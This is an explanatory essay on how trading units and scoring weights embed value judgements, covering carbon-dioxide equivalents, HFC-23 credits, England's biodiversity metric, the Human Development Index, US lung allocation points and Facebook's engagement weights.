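In an environmental trading scheme, someone may cause harm if they pay someone else to prevent or repair an equal amount elsewhere, so regulators have to define "equal". Most schemes use a physical unit, such as a tonne of gas or an acre of marsh. Unlike cost-benefit analysts, regulators seldom use money for this, partly because the surveys used to price nature are slow and disputed.

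### What a unit treats as equal

Trading can make environmental protection cheaper. A government limits total pollution and issues permits. A factory that can cut its emissions cheaply does so and sells its spare permits to one that can't. Salzman and Ruhl (2001), in *Apples for Oranges*, cite estimates that under the American market in sulphur dioxide permits, which aimed to reduce acid rain, compliance cost up to 40% less than it would have under conventional rules. But they argue that a trade protects the environment only if the things exchanged are alike in the ways that matter, so they look for hidden differences in kind, place and time.

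Volatile organic compounds, which help to form smog, include more than 600 chemicals. Some, such as benzene, cause cancer, but a market that trades them by the tonne treats them all alike. Location also matters. In Los Angeles, oil refineries could avoid reducing these emissions by buying and scrapping old cars. Critics said that fumes once spread over 12,000 square miles now came from 20 square miles, close to two Latino communities. Timing matters too. If a developer drains a mature wooded swamp and plants seedlings elsewhere, there is less habitat than before for years, even if the new site is much larger.

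A more detailed unit could include such differences, but someone has to pay for the measurements. Regulators of American wetlands have used about 40 assessment methods, some covering flood control and water quality, yet most trades were measured only in acres. Salzman and Ruhl compare this to bad money driving out good. Regulators can also keep a crude unit and restrict who may trade with whom, but if the restrictions are too tight, hardly anyone will have a trading partner.

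An exchange rate between habitats can also lead to the loss of one of them. In one of their examples, an acre of habitat A counts as five acres of habitat B, but A costs $10,000 an acre and B costs $3,000. A developer who destroys five acres of B can replace them with five more acres of B for $15,000 or one acre of A for $10,000. If every developer follows the rules and takes the cheaper option, B gradually disappears.

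### Carbon dioxide equivalent

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so it makes no difference to the climate where a tonne of it comes from. Other greenhouse gases differ from it in strength and in how long they last. To trade them together, governments convert each into carbon dioxide equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect over a chosen period. The conversion rate is the gas's global warming potential:

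global warming potential = heat trapped by 1 tonne of the gas over the period ÷ heat trapped by 1 tonne of carbon dioxide over the same period

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on the subject, gave these values for methane from fossil fuels in its 2021 assessment:

| Period | Carbon dioxide equivalent of 1 tonne of methane |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 82.5 tonnes |
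| 100 years | 29.8 tonnes |
| 500 years | 10 tonnes |

Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide while it lasts, but most of it breaks down within about 20 years, whereas much of the carbon dioxide remains for centuries. Between years 20 and 100, the total heat trapped by the methane grows by only about a fifth, while the total for carbon dioxide more than triples.

Suppose a gas company can afford either to stop a one-tonne methane leak or to avoid 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Over 20 years, the leak is worse because it counts as 82.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Over 100 years, it counts as 29.8 tonnes, so the company should cut carbon dioxide instead. Scientists can use physics to predict the warming from each choice in every future year, but not to determine how much the next two decades matter compared with the end of the century. The IPCC acknowledged in 2013 that the choice of period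 is a value judgement and that no scientific argument singles out 100 years.

Governments nevertheless compare greenhouse gases over 100 years in their reports under the Paris Agreement, as they did under the Kyoto Protocol. New York's 2019 climate law uses 20 years. Marcus Sarofim and Michael Giordano calculated in 2018 that using the 100-year values is roughly equivalent to discounting climate damage by 3.3% a year. On that estimate, anyone who trades in carbon dioxide equivalent accepts a discount rate, and critics and defenders of cost-benefit analysis disagreed about which rate to choose.

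Salzman and Ruhl call global warming potential a proxy for the damage each extra tonne of gas does to society, which traders would ideally measure. They add that a common unit conceals differences in how well anyone can measure each gas. Inspectors know much more about the sources of some industrial gases than about methane leaks, so a recorded tonne of those gases is more trustworthy than a recorded tonne of methane.

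### Credits for destroying HFC-23

The conversion rate had strange effects in factories making HCFC-22, a refrigerant. These factories also produce HFC-23, a waste gas, usually between 1.5 and 4 tonnes for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent it kept out of the air. Companies and governments in richer countries bought these credits so that they could emit more themselves. One tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide under the protocol, so burning it earned about 11,700 credits.

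In *Is the global carbon market working?* (2007), the legal scholar Michael Wara estimated that buyers would spend about €4.7 billion on HFC-23 credits by 2012, although destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. At €10 a credit, a factory would earn €117,000 for each tonne it burned and, by the same ratio, spend about €2,500. Wara calculated that manufacturers could make almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. He suggested that rich countries pay for the incinerators directly.

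Such profits gave factories a reason to make more waste. To prevent this, the mechanism admitted only established factories, limited credits to past levels of refrigerant production, and refused credits for waste above 3% of output. But a factory that could have kept its waste to 1.5% still had a reason to stay near 3%. Lambert Schneider examined the projects' records in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) and found that some plants produced less waste gas when they could not claim credits for it. Production varies for other reasons too, so no single plant's record proves that managers did this deliberately.

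The evidence is stronger from Russia, where projects earned credits under a separate part of the Kyoto Protocol with weaker international supervision. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported in 2015 that every Russian project destroying HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another potent greenhouse gas, raised its waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits for the extra. Only a few plants were involved, but demand for their products does not easily explain the timing. If a factory makes gas in order to destroy it, the credit raises total emissions, because the buyer emits another tonne without any cut elsewhere to offset it.

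These abuses arose because factories received the same price for very cheap reductions as for expensive ones, and could influence the level of waste from which officials measured reductions. A more accurate global warming potential would not have corrected either fault. HFC-23 does trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, and later estimates were even higher than 11,700.

In 2011 the mechanism's board cut the amount of waste gas that could earn credits from 3% to 1% of refrigerant output. The European Union, the largest buyer, banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market starting in 2013. Some governments then regulated the gas directly. In 2016, for example, India ordered its manufacturers to destroy it at their own expense.

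Ending the credits also carried a risk, because factories have no reason to run their incinerators unless they are paid or legally required to. Kieran Stanley and colleagues reported in 2020 that global HFC-23 emissions, estimated from atmospheric measurements, had reached a record high in 2018. Emissions would have fallen sharply if China and India had destroyed as much of the gas as they reported. Although the credits had encouraged waste, they had also paid to destroy gas that factories would otherwise have released.

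### England's biodiversity unit

Carbon traders at least deal in gases that all warm the planet. A pond and a hedge have much less in common. Since February 2024, however, most large new developments in England have had to leave habitats worth at least 10% more than those they found, and many smaller ones have had to do so since that April. The policy is called biodiversity net gain. The formula comes from the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra). For habitats that ecologists measure by area, Defra's *Statutory biodiversity metric (including small sites)* (2023) calculates:

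units before building = area in hectares × distinctiveness × condition × location

units from new habitat = area in hectares × distinctiveness × condition × location × difficulty × time × distance

| Factor | Scores | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | 0 to 8 | How rare and rich in species this type of habitat is |
| Condition | usually 1 to 3 | The state of this particular patch |
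| Location | 1 to 1.15 | Whether the local plan for nature favours this habitat here |
| Difficulty | 0.1 to 1 | How reliably people can create this habitat |
| Time | 0.32 to 1 | How many years it needs to reach the promised condition |
| Distance | 0.5 to 1 | How far the new habitat is from the site, if it is elsewhere |

A hectare of the rarest habitat in poor condition is worth 8 units, the same as two hectares of common grass in moderate condition, but the rules forbid developers to replace the first with the second. Developers must normally replace a habitat that scores 6 for distinctiveness with the same type, and can replace common grass with anything at least as distinctive. Hedges and rivers have separate units, which nobody may convert into units for land.

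The scheme excludes ancient woodland and other habitats that Defra considers irreplaceable from its common scale of biodiversity units, and developers must agree compensation for them case by case. Even where the scale applies, Defra's *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024) describes the units as a proxy and warns that they do not replace expert advice.

### A one-hectare site

Suppose a developer wants to build on one hectare of ordinary grass in moderate condition, in a place that the local plan does not single out. The grass scores 2 for distinctiveness and 2 for condition:

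1 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 units

The developer must therefore end up with 4.4 units. Houses and roads will cover 0.7 hectares and score nothing. On the rest, the developer will sow a meadow with a distinctiveness of 4 and aim for moderate condition. Assume that such a meadow is easy to create and takes five years, for which the time score is 0.837:

0.3 × 4 × 2 × 1 × 1 × 0.837 = 2.0 units

That leaves 2.4 units to buy. A farmer in the same district offers to turn cropland, worth 2 units a hectare, into a meadow in good condition. If this takes ten years, the time score is 0.700 and the meadow is worth 4 × 3 × 0.700 = 8.4 units a hectare, a gain of 6.4. The developer needs to pay for about 0.37 hectares, or 0.5 hectares if the farm is in a neighbouring district and 0.75 if it is further away.

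The developer has met the 10% requirement, although the open land has shrunk by 0.7 hectares. People who walked their dogs on the grass have lost most of it, and the formula does not include this loss.

The result also depends heavily on how the ecologist rates the grass's condition. If she rates it as poor, the grass is worth only 2 units, the target falls to 2.2, and the developer has to buy about 0.2 units instead of 2.4. The developer hires the ecologist, although the planning authority reviews her work.

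The time scores account for delay by reducing the value of future habitat by about 3.5% a year, the rate the British Treasury uses for future benefits in general. Because of the five-year wait, the developer has to sow about a fifth more meadow for the same number of units. The extra meadow makes up for the delay in the unit count, but it will come too late for animals that lose their food this spring.

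### Whether units track wildlife

The calculation uses habitats as a proxy for species, so an ecologist can complete it without counting any birds. *England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity* (2024), by Cicely Marshall and colleagues, compared the metric's scores with wildlife records at sites in England. It found that sites with higher scores had more plant species, but it found no such relationship for birds or butterflies. In the same year, Natalie Duffus and colleagues reported that the units were a poor proxy for invertebrates, including insects and spiders.

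One likely reason is that ecologists judge distinctiveness and condition largely by vegetation. The formula also ignores the size and isolation of each patch. Ten separate 0.1-hectare plots score the same as one hectare of the same quality, although some birds will not nest in small fragments. These studies show that a 10% rise in units is weak evidence of a 10% rise in animal life, but they compared existing sites, so they cannot show how wildlife will respond to habitats created under the policy.

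### What developers promised and what they built

Several councils asked developers for gains in biodiversity before the national law began. Sophus zu Ermgassen and colleagues collected the assessments that developers submitted to six of these councils in 2020 and early 2021. The plans would reduce the area of non-urban habitat by 34%. In return, developers promised smaller areas of better habitat, which would often come years later. About 95% of the units would come from land on or beside the development, where the researchers doubted that anyone could enforce the promises.

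A survey of finished estates suggests that the doubt was reasonable. Kiera Chapman, Malcolm Tait and Sarah Postlethwaite visited 42 new housing developments for *Lost Nature* (2024), a report for the campaign group Wild Justice. They found only 53% of the ecological features that the developers had promised, and about three-quarters of the bat and bird boxes were missing. Planners had approved these estates before the 10% requirement took effect, so the survey cannot show whether the new law has improved matters. Most large developments approved since 2024 are too recent for their new habitats to have matured.

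### Is a poor unit better than none?

Defenders of biodiversity units can accept most of this and reply that without a unit many losses would go uncompensated. A planner can check an offer against a requirement of 2.4 units, but a request for "something for wildlife" may produce only a few shrubs. The units also give developers a reason to avoid damage. In an example from the official guidance, *Calculate biodiversity value with the statutory biodiversity metric*, a developer would have to provide 22 units after building on a wood but only 8.8 after building on grass.

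The policy has raised money. Biodiversity Units UK, cited in Mondaq's *Reducing The BNG Burden For Smaller Developers*, put the market at nearly £100 million a year in 2026, almost three times the previous year's total, with 268 habitat banks (sites that sell units to developers). The firm has an interest in the market, and sales figures don't measure whether wildlife has benefited. Evidence from other countries is mixed. A 2019 review led by zu Ermgassen found that about a third of the compensation schemes and projects studied had reported fully replacing what was lost. Most of these were in wetlands, and many of those studies measured only area.

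The defence also holds only if the same building would have gone ahead without trading. Salzman and Ruhl doubt this for American wetlands, where developers were supposed to avoid damage first and compensate only as a last resort. In practice, being able to compensate elsewhere made permits easier to get. If officials approve a project only because the developer can buy units, the result should be compared with an undamaged wetland.

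The government has made the defenders' comparison more realistic for small sites in England by removing the requirement. Since 6 August 2026, new applications for sites of up to 0.2 hectares have been exempt unless the development harms a priority habitat, one that the law lists as especially important for conservation. Mondaq's *Government Proposes Targeted Biodiversity Net Gain Reforms* reports the government's forecast that about half of the residential permissions previously covered would become exempt, but that the number of existing units for which developers compensate would fall by only about 12%. Bristol Tree Forum's *Small sites, big losses* (2026), which analysed 505 developers' plans, also finds that about half of sites drop out. The group, which campaigns for trees, argues that the losses are serious, but the government's forecast suggests that most exempt sites contained little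 habitat that the metric valued.

According to Thomson Snell & Passmore's *BNG Update* (2026), regulatory advisers judged the government's assessment of the change unfit for purpose, partly because it did not explain why the balance between nature and business had shifted. The same rules let other small developments buy units elsewhere without first trying to provide them on site. Exempt sites still have some protection, because planners can refuse a project that would significantly harm wildlife. The scheme has also been extended to large infrastructure projects, which must meet the 10% requirement if they apply for consent from 2 November 2026.

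A further exemption, announced in the Budget of 28 October 2026, covers housing on previously developed land of up to 1.5 hectares. The bird charity RSPB objects in *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026) that the exemption applies whatever the land's value to nature. Its example is Canvey Wick, a former oil refinery site with 3,200 species. Canvey Wick is much too big for the exemption, but smaller abandoned sites can also be rich in insects. The metric can give such land a high score, but an exempt developer does not have to calculate it.

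Researchers could test the defence by comparing how wildlife changed after building on sites just below the 0.2-hectare limit with how it changed on sites just above it, including any land where developers bought units. They would also have to check whether developers had drawn site boundaries to enclose 0.19 hectares and escape the requirement, much as hospitals discharged patients just before the four-hour mark.

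## Weights in the Human Development Index and in lung allocation

Developers and campaigners study England's biodiversity formula closely because money depends on it. Far more people see the Human Development Index (HDI), a score that the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has given countries since 1990 as an alternative to measures such as GDP. Few of them know how much income the HDI formula treats as equal to a year of life. American patients, surgeons and officials, by contrast, argued about the weights in the score for allocating donated lungs before hospitals began using it in 2023, and were still arguing in 2026.

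### A year of life in dollars

UNDP first converts each component of the HDI into an index between 0 and 1. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), the scale for life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years, and the scale for income per person runs from $100 to $75,000, after adjusting for differences in prices. If L is life expectancy and Y is income per person:

health index = (L − 20) ÷ (85 − 20)

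income index = (ln Y − ln 100) ÷ (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

Because the income index uses natural logarithms, each doubling of income adds the same amount. UNDP's reason is that an extra dollar does less to widen people's opportunities when they already have plenty of money. The education index is the average of two figures, one for the years adults have spent at school and one for the years children can expect to spend there. UNDP then multiplies the three indices and takes the cube root, which gives their geometric mean:

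HDI = (health index × education index × income index)^(1/3)

In 2023, for example, Benin scored 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, which makes an HDI of 0.515.

UNDP's *Training Material for Producing National Human Development Reports* (2015) attributes the equal weights of the HDI's three indices to a "normative judgement" that they are equally important. In the HDI formula, equal weight means that a 1% rise in any of the three indices has the same effect on the HDI. The number of dollars that equals a year of life still varies from country to country.

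One more year of life expectancy raises the health index by a fraction 1 ÷ (L − 20) of its current value. One more dollar raises the income index by a fraction 1 ÷ [Y(ln Y − ln 100)]. Dividing the first fraction by the second gives the extra income that would make up for losing a year:

income equal to one year of life = Y(ln Y − ln 100) ÷ (L − 20)

| | Poorer country | Richer country |
|---|---|---|
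| Income per person | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Life expectancy | 60 | 80 |
| Income equal to one year of life | $58 | $5,180 |
| The same, using a simple average of the indices | $102 | $5,090 |

Income is 50 times as high in the richer country, but a year of life is worth 90 times as much there. The bottom row uses a simple average of the three indices, as UNDP did until 2010, but with today's scales. Under that formula, a year of life is worth about 10% of income in every country. Switching to the geometric mean hardly changes the figure for the richer country but cuts the poorer country's by more than 40%.

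The same method gives the rate at which the HDI trades schooling against life expectancy. In Benin, one more year of schooling for the average adult raises the HDI by the same amount as about 3.4 more years of life expectancy. Some people may think that rate is right, but it can't be worked out from the words "equal weight" alone.

### Ravallion's criticism and UNDP's reply

Martin Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated the value of a year of life implied by the 2010 index for each country. It ranged from $0.51 in Zimbabwe to about $9,000 in the richest countries. Under the index's formula, Zimbabwe could raise its HDI with a policy that shortened the average life by a year and increased income by 52 cents a person. Ravallion noted that UNDP's annual reports had never explicitly discussed such trade-offs.

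Zimbabwe's figure was so low partly because of the income scale. In the 2010 edition, UNDP set the bottom of the scale at $163, the lowest income it had observed since 1980. Zimbabwe's income was about $176, so its income index was close to zero, and a few cents made a large proportional difference to it. With the $100 minimum that UNDP adopted the following year, Zimbabwe's figure would have been nearly $4. The new minimum removed the most extreme results, but a year of life in a poor country still has a low implied value, such as the $58 in the table.

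Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, replied for UNDP in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that the HDI measures people's capabilities, meaning their opportunities to lead lives they find worthwhile, and not how much anyone values being alive. Extra income adds a lot to those opportunities where people lack food and shelter, and almost nothing in a rich country. The huge ratio between rich and poor countries therefore reflects how little a dollar does for the rich.

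Rodríguez also defended the geometric mean. With a simple average, the importance of health does not depend on how healthy a country is. He thought this was wrong, because a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic should put more emphasis on health than before. He added that the change had made little difference to Africa's overall position, lowering its average HDI from 64.1% of the world average to 62.3%.

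Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found it inconsistent that Rodríguez dismissed the index's trade-offs as irrelevant but defended the geometric mean because it improved them. Ravallion also denied that the falling value of income explained everything, because the weight on life expectancy itself had dropped in poor countries.

The formula supports Ravallion's last point. In Benin, an extra year of life expectancy adds about 0.0042 to the HDI, compared with 0.0051 under a simple average. The geometric mean does respond to an epidemic as Rodríguez wanted. If life expectancy in the poorer country in the table fell from 60 to 50, the value of an extra year would rise from $58 to $77, but it would still be below the $102 that a simple average gives in both cases.

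Ravallion proposed using an index devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which also gives more weight to a component when it is low but treats income differently. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, a later article in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, concluded that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but rank countries less sensibly. A critic who examines only the trade-offs or only the rankings may therefore choose a replacement that is worse on the other.

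Rodríguez is right that a low figure for Zimbabwe does not mean that UNDP thinks a Zimbabwean's life is worth less. But governments and journalists read a rise in the HDI as progress, and Ravallion warns that a poor country's HDI could rise while its health system collapses, as long as its economy grew a little. Neither names a government that gave up years of life to improve its ranking. The likelier harm is that readers mistake a worsening situation for an improving one.

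### The lung score and its components

The United States has too few donated lungs for everyone who needs one. From 2005, hospitals ranked patients by a score that, according to MDedge's *Replacing lung allocation score*, gave the risk of dying within a year on the waiting list twice the weight of the chance of surviving a year after a transplant. Patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor also had priority over those further away. In an example from Pulmonary Fibrosis News' *Why the new system for organ allocation is an improvement*, a patient 230 nautical miles away could get the lung ahead of a much sicker one at 251.

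On 9 March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, replaced this system with a Composite Allocation Score. In a paper for its board, OPTN (2021) had explained that lungs would be the first organ to move to "continuous distribution", which replaces hard boundaries with points. Patients can get up to 100 points, divided as follows in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025):

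| Component | Points in 2023 | What earns points | Value it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 25 | Few expected days of life in the next year without a transplant | Urgency |
| Outcome after transplant | 25 | Many expected days of life in the five years after a transplant | Getting the most life from each lung |
| Biological disadvantage | 15 | A blood type, height or set of antibodies that rules out many donors (5 each) | Fairness to patients who are hard to match |
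| Patient access | 25 | Joining the list before the age of 18 (20), or having donated an organ (5) | Priority for children, and repaying donors |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | Being close to the donor | Saving time and money |

In a talk published by the Organ Donation Alliance (2024), the vice-chair of OPTN's lung committee described this as a balance between utility, which favours patients who would gain the most years of life, and equity, which favours those whose need is most urgent or who are hardest to match.

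These rules also imply trade-offs. Five years of expected life after a transplant earns 25 points, so each year earns 5. Someone who once donated a kidney gets 5 points, so she ranks as if her expected life after the transplant were a year longer. A patient with blood type O gets 5 points and one with type A gets 0.3, a difference equal to about 11 months of expected life. Children get 20 points, equal to four years.

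Urgency points, by contrast, rise steeply as death gets closer. A patient expected to live for half of the next year gets about 4 of the 25 points, while one expected to live for a tenth of it gets nearly 18. Urgency and survival both have a weight of 25%, but differences in urgency have little effect on the ranking of patients who are not yet close to death.

### How OPTN chose the weights

OPTN invited patients, donors' families, transplant professionals and the public to compare considerations two at a time, stating which should count for more and by how much. The exercise was based on a method called the analytic hierarchy process, which turns such answers into weights. Suppose someone answered that urgency and survival after transplant should count equally, and that each should count four times as much as distance. The weights for urgency, survival and distance would then be in the ratio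 4:4:1, or about 44%, 44% and 11%. If she had instead answered that survival should count twice as much as urgency, but kept her other answers the same, her answers would conflict, and the method would look for the weights that fit them best.

Researchers also used statistics to estimate which weights would have produced rankings similar to the old system's. The estimates show what policy makers had been trading off, perhaps without realising it. But if the old policy undervalued long-term survival, the estimated weight for it will also be too low.

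According to the transplant researcher Maryam Valapour, several rounds of preference analysis led to weights of 15% for biology and 20% for patient access. The final policy raised the weight for patient access to 25%. The lung committee wanted more evidence before setting the weights for urgency, survival and efficiency, so analysts simulated each proposed formula using records of real patients and donors. They estimated how many people would die waiting, who would get a transplant and how far the lungs would travel. The committee chose equal weights for urgency and survival, and extended the period for judging survival from one year to five.

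*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, which Miller prepared for the committee and OPTN published for comment, contained nine pages on relative weights and 13 on how the change might affect particular groups of patients. UNDP's reports had contained nothing comparable about the HDI's trade-offs.

Asking people in the abstract how much distance should matter is a weak test of what they value, because few can tell what a weight of 10% would do. Simulations estimate consequences that people can judge, such as how many more patients would die if lungs travelled less. People still have to decide whether the savings would be worth those deaths, and a simulation can be wrong.

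### Two patients and one lung

Maria and Tom are invented patients who both match an available lung. Maria is in a hospital 800 nautical miles from the donor, and Tom is 200 nautical miles away. Without a transplant, Maria can expect to live for half of the next year and Tom for 300 of the next 365 days. After a transplant, Maria can expect to live for 3.5 of the next five years and Tom for 3.9. Both are adults who have never donated an organ, and they have the same blood type, height and antibodies, so the table leaves out these factors.

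| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Survival after transplant | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Distance | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| Total with the 2023 weights | 29.4 | 29.0 |
| Total if efficiency counts for 15% instead of 10% | 32.0 | 32.2 |
| Total under the rule that took effect in 2026 | 27.2 | 32.2 |

With the 2023 weights, Maria gets the lung. Raising the weight of efficiency to 15% and reducing the others in proportion puts Tom narrowly ahead.

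When OPTN made that change to the weights in May 2026, it also replaced the scale that converts distance into points. Being 600 nautical miles further away lowered Maria's score by about 1 point under the old scale and lowers it by about 6 under the new one. Measured in expected life after a transplant, the penalty has risen from about two and a half months to almost 16. Most of that increase comes from the new scale, because changing the weight from 10% to 15% would alone have raised the penalty to only about four months.

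### Results, and the patients with blood type O

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review in a medical journal, reports that early national and multicentre studies found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The score probably contributed to these improvements, but the studies cannot show how much. They compare the years before and after the change, when the supply of donors and lung preservation technology were also changing. No similar group of American patients remained under the old rules to serve as a comparison, as Scotland did when England introduced its waiting-time targets.

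Patients with blood type O did worse under the new score. They can safely accept lungs only from type O donors, while anyone can accept a type O lung. The old rules protected them by giving priority to patients whose blood type was identical to the donor's, and the new score dropped that rule. Neeraj Sinha, who works at a transplant institution, writes in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* that transplant rates for type O patients fell soon after the score came into use in March 2023, and that the simulations had underestimated the effect. OPTN raised the points for type O to 5 on 27 September that year, and Sinha says that their transplant rates then improved.

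The correction did not fully solve the problem, and in 2025 the lung committee proposed further help for type O patients. By then, the organisations that recover organs from donors were increasingly offering lungs to patients out of order. The Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, found that this rise coincided with the new score. Such offers also make the score's effects harder to measure, because whether a patient gets a transplant may depend little on the score. OPTN's board postponed the changes for type O and looked for a way to make the ranked list easier to follow. In November 2025 it used an emergency procedure to approve the greater emphasis on distance.

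Many of the public comments submitted in May 2026 opposed the change. William Simmons, who had received a lung, wrote that patients like him would die. He cited a letter in which 17 patient groups said that the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change and that early modelling had suggested more high-risk patients would die waiting. The heads of the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital argued that hospitals unwilling to send for distant lungs could already decline them. An anonymous transplant physician wrote that public scrutiny had reduced out-of-order offers before the change.

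These are opponents' claims, and the patients' fears may be wrong. A lung that travels a shorter distance may reach someone sooner, and a ranked list doesn't protect patients if coordinators ignore it. But OPTN says the change will not end all out-of-order offers. The emergency rule expires after a year unless the board adopts it permanently.

Sinha would restore the old weights. If OPTN insists on 15% for efficiency, he thinks it should take the five points from children, whose advantage he believes would still be decisive, and not from biology, urgency or survival. Parents of children on the waiting list might well disagree, and the formula cannot resolve that disagreement.

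OPTN intends to move other organs to the same kind of score, but it had not done so for hearts by October 2026. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes a proposal to replace the six urgency categories for heart patients with a calculated risk. In tests on past data, the patients ranked first by the new score were more likely to die within six weeks without a transplant (15.7%) than those ranked first by the current categories (11.2%). The new score is a better measure of urgency, but it doesn't determine how much urgency should count relative to distance or survival after a transplant.

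### A set of policies for livers

Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues took a different approach to donated livers, which the philosopher Kangyu Wang describes in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025). They used a simulation based on American patient records to test hundreds of versions of seven schemes for sharing livers across the country. One version ranks every patient by urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance. For each version they recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, the distance livers travelled and how sick the recipients were. They plotted the results as trade-off curves and left the choice to policy makers.

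Suppose policy A leads to 1,000 deaths a year and livers travel an average of 300 miles, B leads to 980 deaths and 400 miles, and C leads to 1,010 deaths and 350 miles. On these two measures nobody has a reason to choose C, because A has fewer deaths and shorter journeys. A and B are both efficient, or on the Pareto frontier, because neither can be improved on one measure without a loss on the other. To choose between them, policy makers must decide whether saving 20 lives a year is worth moving livers an average of 100 miles farther.

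This makes the disagreement understandable to a patient or a politician. People may find it easier to compare 20 deaths with 100 miles than to choose between a weight of 10% and 15% for distance. Bertsimas and other researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later helped the lung committee explore its options in a similar way, so the two methods can be combined.

The curves leave out anything the researchers did not record. If they had studied lungs without recording results by blood type, a policy that harmed type O patients could have looked efficient. Wang adds that efficiency is weak evidence that an option is a serious contender, since one efficient option can be obviously better than another. A liver policy that prevented one death by flying every organ across the country might be efficient, but few people would choose it. Once policy makers have chosen, hospitals still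 need a rule that ranks patients, so someone has to set the size of the distance penalty.

### What open weighting achieves

UNDP published the HDI formula too, so anyone who knew some calculus could have worked out the value it gave to a year of life. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, expected that most users would not realise how far that value had fallen in poor countries. OPTN published its formula, but also asked people about the weights and showed them what different choices might do. Its score affects patients and doctors directly, so they have a strong reason to check it. The consultation and this scrutiny probably both helped OPTN correct the points for type O quickly.

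Published weights also let people make precise objections. The patients and surgeons who wrote to OPTN in May 2026 could name the five points they wanted back and the groups that had lost them. Under the old lung rules, a patient just outside the 250-mile boundary could complain that the boundary was unfair, but the rules contained no figure for how much distance should count relative to illness.

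Public debate is weaker evidence that the weights are right. The people who answer a questionnaire about lung transplants are not a random sample, and an average of their answers can hide sharp disagreement, such as over how much priority children should get. A different group might have produced different weights through the same open process. If the values have no common measure, as some philosophers argue, no process could have found the correct weights, though an open one would still give patients some say in the choice.

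The 2026 revision also shows that a public process can leave an important trade-off hard to see. OPTN's public summary mentions the new distance scale but describes the change in efficiency's weight as a rise from 10% to 15%. Readers would have to apply the formulas to both scales to find that 600 extra nautical miles now lower the score of a patient like Maria by six times as many points as before. OPTN plans to track deaths, transplants and travel distances every month, broken down by blood type, height and other characteristics. These data should show who gains and who loses from the new rule, but the rule would be easier to judge if OPTN also published how many months of life each extra hundred miles now outweighs.

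## Engagement scores on Facebook

Patients who disliked the weights in the lung score could look them up and write to OPTN about them, but Facebook guarded its ranking formula closely, so its users could not do the same. Much of what outsiders know about Facebook's weights comes from internal documents that journalists obtained in 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, uses these documents to describe a major change to the News Feed, the scroll of posts where nearly three billion users spent most of their time on the platform.

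### How a score orders two posts

A Facebook user's friends, groups and pages produce more posts than she has time to read. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely she is to like it, comment on it or respond in some other way. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results and puts the highest-scoring post first. Twitter (now X) used the same approach. Its ranking in April 2023 relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

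Suppose the system is choosing between a friend's photo of her new baby and an article attacking a politician. The percentages here are invented, and the weights are points that Facebook adopted in 2018:

| | Weight | Baby photo | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% | 6% |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0% | 3% |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 3% |
| Score | | 0.80 | 1.40 |

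The article ranks above the photo, although the user is six times as likely to like the photo. Comments account for 0.90 of the article's 1.40 points, and a comment counts the same whether she praises the article or calls its author a liar.

### The 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would do more to help people interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz found another motive in memos and training videos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The two motives are compatible, but Facebook said much less in public about the decline.

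The company measured its success in "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The example above leaves out this adjustment. If the adjustment favoured friends strongly enough, the baby photo could come first.

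Zuckerberg was right that people would spend less time on the platform. In tests in August 2018, the change also slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. An internal memo reported that posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and that users found them more meaningful.

### What Facebook's staff found, and what the company said

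The memos describe harm mainly in news and politics. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading furthest. He cited a list of things white people are "guilty of saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone would have scored the same as 480,000 likes.

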